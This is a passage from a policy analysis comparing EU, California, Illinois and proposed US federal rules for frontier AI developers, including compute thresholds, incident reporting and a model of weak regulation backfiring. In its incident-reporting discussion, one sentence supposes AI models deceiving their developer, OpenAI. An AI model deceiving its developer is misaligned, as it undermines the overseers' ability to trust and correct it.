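| Threshold for the main duties | Over 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the European Commission | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue | As in California | As in California |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce large-scale risks, secure the weights | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish summaries of risk assessments | Publish and follow a safety framework | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit |
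| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines a year later | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits in 2028 |

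The Illinois penalties and dates come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the largest EU fine would be €600 million. California's $1 million fine would be trivial for the same company, so the state depends more on the embarrassment of a public violation.

All three state laws mainly require companies to publish their own plans and follow them. SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must address, including how the developer defines dangerous capabilities, secures its weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. The law doesn't set a maximum acceptable level of risk, so a developer could legally publish a framework that addresses all ten subjects but commits it to very little on each.

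Illinois's audits don't close this gap. The auditor only checks whether the company has done what the law requires, which includes following its own framework, so the audits have the same weakness as those under the White House accord. Illinois's audits should still catch a company that publishes a good framework and ignores it. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, consider them a significant step beyond what the other two states require.

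The EU's rules are closer to a set standard. Developers above its threshold must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, and the Commission can order a company to take further precautions or withdraw a model. But the Act gives few measurable limits, and the code of practice that fills in the details is voluntary. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that California makes developers publish information that the EU has them give to regulators. Customers and rivals can compare public reports, but companies can be more open about their weaknesses in confidential ones.

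The California law's definitions allow a developer to leave a danger out of its risk assessment if the same information is publicly available from a source other than an AI model of this kind. A developer therefore can't leave out a danger just because a competitor's careless model already provides the information, although the law doesn't stop the developer from deciding to accept that danger.

California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so California would probably have required a report only if the models involved had also deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. A regulator that relied on these reports would not learn of many of the near misses that reveal a careless developer.

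### How a company can escape one law but not another

Engineers often estimate the operations used to train a language model with a simple formula:

Operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training data. If a model uses only some of its parameters at a time, only those count.

Suppose a start-up with revenue of $120 million sells its models in Europe and the United States. It trains one with 100 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is three times the EU's threshold but less than a third of California's. Its duties change as it grows:

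| Stage | Operations | Revenue in the previous year | EU duties | California duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First release | 3 × 10²⁵ | $120 million | All | None |
| After more training | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | $120 million | All | A basic report on each new model, and incident reports |
| After winning more customers | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | $600 million | All | All, including a safety framework |

California adds the computing used for extra training to the total for the original training. But the law appears to count only computing that a company has used itself, so a company that downloads a frontier model and removes its safeguards would not become a frontier developer.

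The revenue test also has gaps. It uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose sales rise suddenly has months before the full duties apply. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and hardly any customers would count as small, however dangerous its model. A federal draft from June 2026 would have widened this gap by applying a revenue threshold to the lighter duties too, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

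Real models can also fall below the thresholds. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, was a serious competitor to the leading American models of its day. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Newer models may well have needed more.

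Critics of SB 1047, an earlier California bill, had predicted this problem. According to a Carnegie Endowment (2025) review of state bills, they argued that a fixed computing threshold could miss smaller models with worrying abilities while catching routine work. The European Commission can designate a model below its threshold, for example because of the model's abilities or number of users. California's process is slower. Its Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions by January 2027 and every year after that, but the changes take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

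Governments could avoid some of these differences by agreeing on a definition. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that disagreements about definitions and scope seem minor but have often delayed legislation.

### What Congress is considering

By early December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three main proposals on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, but they differ in how much they demand of developers, as Hashim and colleagues explain:

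| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Compliance with government safety standards |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |

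The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to setting a minimum safety standard for frontier developers. Evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, because an accident could happen even at that stage. The government could limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

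Most of this would take 18 months to start, although the government could issue emergency orders almost at once. If open-weight models stay three to eight months behind the leading closed models, new abilities could spread from closed models to open-weight ones at least twice in that time.

The proposals have changed quickly. In July, the original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on developers to prevent AI catastrophes, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). It also included fines of up to $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order, so a company that defied an order for 30 days could owe $300 million for one violation.

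In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged the Senate to let government rather than companies set the standards, and to preserve stronger state laws. None of the three proposals now overrides such laws. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that states could demand more than the federal minimum (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But the bill would cover only frontier AI, so it would set no minimum for a small company with an ordinary chatbot.

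None of the three bills is likely to pass before January 2027, when a new Congress meets and sponsors have to reintroduce unfinished bills. Maloy is the only Republican among the sponsors, and a bill would also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### Why concentrate on the frontier

New dangers usually appear first in the most capable models. As long as only one company's model can help someone design a biological weapon, regulating other developers does nothing to reduce that risk. Inspecting that company gives everyone else time to prepare before cheaper models can do the same.

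A regulator can also inspect a few companies more thoroughly than it can inspect many. A regulator with 60 specialists, for example, could assign ten to each of six frontier developers, enough to read internal documents, test unreleased models and check security. If it had to supervise 300 developers, each specialist would be responsible for five and would probably only have time to check paperwork. Such superficial inspections are least useful for security, which is also the area outsiders know least about.

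Small companies would find it harder to afford compliance with the same rules. This was part of the argument for the original FRONTIER Act, whose duties varied with a developer's size. "Not every AI developer should be regulated the same way," its co-sponsor Scott Franklin said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Heavy rules for everyone could also leave the market to the largest companies, and the public would then depend on fewer developers' safeguards.

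Some supporters of rules for the most advanced developers would regulate large companies instead of large models. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that technical thresholds for models quickly become outdated, and compares AI with finance and insurance, where regulators supervise companies because their products change fast. This approach is well suited to preventing accidents during training or internal use, before there is a product to regulate. But it would miss a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply.

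Supporters of focusing on frontier developers disagree about how much to require of them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with compulsory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. There is also a practical objection to setting standards now. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) criticised a federal plan from OpenAI because its most important requirements, including tests for severe risks and outside audits, relied on methods that did not yet exist. A regulator that sets a standard too early may reward companies for passing an unreliable test.

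### Why cover more developers

The argument for wider coverage starts with how quickly abilities spread. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, if an ability first appeared in a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, a developer could reproduce it eight months later with 10²⁶, without crossing California's threshold. After about three years it would fall below the EU's threshold too. The rate is uncertain and may have changed since, but a fixed threshold will cover a shrinking share of the models that have any given dangerous ability.

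California's officials have accepted in principle that small models can be dangerous. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that they could be "equally or even more dangerous", according to Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025). A year later he signed SB 53, which, like SB 1047, exempts small models. The legislature noted in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that it might then need to pass another law. That law could easily come too late, because legislators would have to notice the danger, agree on a bill and wait for it to take effect.

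Companies with little revenue may also be less careful, because they couldn't pay for a serious accident anyway. A revenue threshold exempts these companies from the inspections that could make up for that.

Everyday harms and fake intimate images don't require a frontier model, so rules limited to frontier developers would miss most of the products that cause them. But a law written to prevent bioweapons is a poor way to deal with these harms, even if it covers every developer. California's companion-chatbot law is a better example to follow because it applies to any company that offers a companion chatbot and requires specific precautions.

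Rules that cover every developer don't have to be expensive to follow. For the most serious kinds of misuse, a law could require every developer to run a short official test for dangerous abilities before releasing a model, and impose heavier duties only on those whose models had such an ability. Small companies with harmless models would have to do little beyond the test. A dangerous model would face the same rules whether it was cheap or expensive to build, which makes sense because criminals don't choose models by development cost.

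A threshold based on what a model can do is harder to administer. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology is supposed to prefer definitions that developers can apply before they start training and that outsiders can verify. A company can estimate its computing in advance, but it can't be sure what a model will be able to do. It could also deliberately test the model badly to stay below the threshold, so the regulator would have to repeat some tests. Computing and revenue limits could still serve as an easy first check, as long as a model that fell below them wasn't automatically exempt.

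### When a low floor makes AI less safe

A weak rule can do more harm than no rule. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use a model with two kinds of company. A developer makes a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as advising patients. They act in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies.
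2. The companies agree how to share the revenue.
3. The developer brings the system to a safety level b₀.
4. The specialist raises it to a final level b₁.

Either company can pull out, in which case both earn nothing. Otherwise, if the developer's share of the revenue is d:

Developer's profit = d × r × b₁ − c₀ × b₀²

Specialist's profit = (1 − d) × r × b₁ − c₁ × (b₁ − b₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ determine how expensive safety is for each company. Because of the squares, each further improvement costs more than the last.

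In Laufer and colleagues' main example, r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1. Suppose the companies also split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each company adds safety until any more would cost more than it earned. Each therefore adds 0.25, and the final level is 0.5.

Now the regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach 0.49. If the developer does nothing, the specialist has to do all the work, but it still makes a tiny profit and so stays in business. The developer's profit rises from 0.188 to 0.245 because it no longer spends anything on safety. It therefore stops contributing, and the final level falls from 0.5 to 0.49. The same calculation for other rules gives:

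| Minimum for the developer | Minimum for the specialist | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| None | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

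With these numbers, a minimum that applies only to the specialist reduces safety if it is between 0.375 and 0.5. Below that range it has no effect, because the developer still earns more by contributing. Above it, safety improves, but the developer takes nearly all the profit.

Minimums for both companies work much better. In the last row, safety doubles and both companies' profits rise. The companies could not have achieved this by promising each other to do more, because once the developer had done its part, the specialist would have gained by breaking its promise. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this could explain why some companies ask for regulation.

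They prove that however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets some, there is a minimum for the specialist that lowers safety. A minimum can backfire in this way only if it is below the level the companies would have reached without regulation, so a regulator might think it harmless because the industry already exceeded it.

Laufer and colleagues also consider a version with three specialists instead of one, in which companies invest in performance as well as safety. In their example, a rule for the specialists alone made two of the three products less safe. A rule for the developer alone made all three slightly safer, and rules for both kinds of company gave the best result.

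These findings count against laws that regulate only the businesses that use AI, not against frontier-focused laws such as SB 53, which place their duties on the developer. The model uses no data from real companies. It assumes that there is only one developer, that everyone who stays in the market obeys the rules, and that customers pay more for a safer product. The last assumption may be realistic for a hospital buying a medical chatbot, but not for safeguards that protect strangers from hackers.

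### Developers abroad and models already released

Governments have several ways to reach a careless developer abroad, most of which work better on closed models than on open-weight ones.

#### Access to the market

The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. The Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes a similar approach. From January 2027, it would bar large frontier developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a fee.

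Losing a market is a weaker threat to a company that gives its model away. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company claimed that it didn't operate in Italy and European law didn't apply to it. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people in Italy could still download DeepSeek's weights.

Under SB 53, making a model available for copying or modification counts as deploying it, so a covered developer must publish its report by the time it releases the weights. Once the weights are released, the state can only use the law to punish the company.

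#### Government purchasing

A government can refuse to buy AI from developers that fail a safety test without regulating the whole market. A large company may then improve its product for everyone rather than make a special version for officials. OpenAI's federal plan included such a condition, though the Institute for Security and Technology's objection about missing test methods applies to it too. The condition wouldn't affect a developer with no government customers or stop criminals from using its model.

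#### Hosting

Many people use open-weight models through a cloud company because they lack the hardware to run them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes, several times the memory of a single high-end AI chip. A law could therefore require cloud companies and download sites to test a model before offering it, or to remove one that failed. These rules would apply to copies the developer no longer controls.

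Such a law would stop ordinary users more reliably than determined ones. A spy agency has its own computers, and a criminal group could rent computers in a country without the law. The law would also become less effective as smaller models, which run on cheaper machines, gained the same abilities.

#### Liability

A victim who wins a case against a foreign developer may never collect the money if the developer has no assets in the victim's country. Courts can more easily enforce a judgment against a local business that builds a product on the foreign model. If that business has to pay for harm to its customers, it has a reason to add safeguards or choose a safer model. Liability is much less useful if nobody can identify the model used in a crime.

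Placing all the responsibility on local businesses resembles the arrangement that backfires in Laufer and colleagues' model. The danger is probably smaller with a free open-weight model, because its developer earns little from the products that others build on it. If the developer's share of the revenue in the example fell from half to a tenth, a minimum for the specialist would reduce safety only if it were set between 0.475 and 0.5. A developer with such a small share would also contribute little to safety, so the specialist would do most of the safety work with or without the rule.

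#### Agreements between countries

Only a developer's own government can easily inspect its offices, question its staff and stop a release before the weights are public. An agreement among the countries with frontier developers, above all the United States and China, could therefore cover companies that foreign laws can't reach. It could set common minimum standards for each government to enforce at home, so that no country's companies gained an advantage by being careless.

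Each government would need a way to check that the other was enforcing the rules, without either having to expose its companies' secrets. A country that refused to sign could also attract developers that wanted to avoid the rules. Even countries that sign can be left with a lot of discretion. For example, the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, lets each country decide how to apply the treaty's principles to private companies.

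Even a strict agreement would apply only to future releases. Once a dangerous open-weight model has spread, governments have to protect its likely targets instead, for example by helping hospitals and banks fix the software flaws that the model can find.
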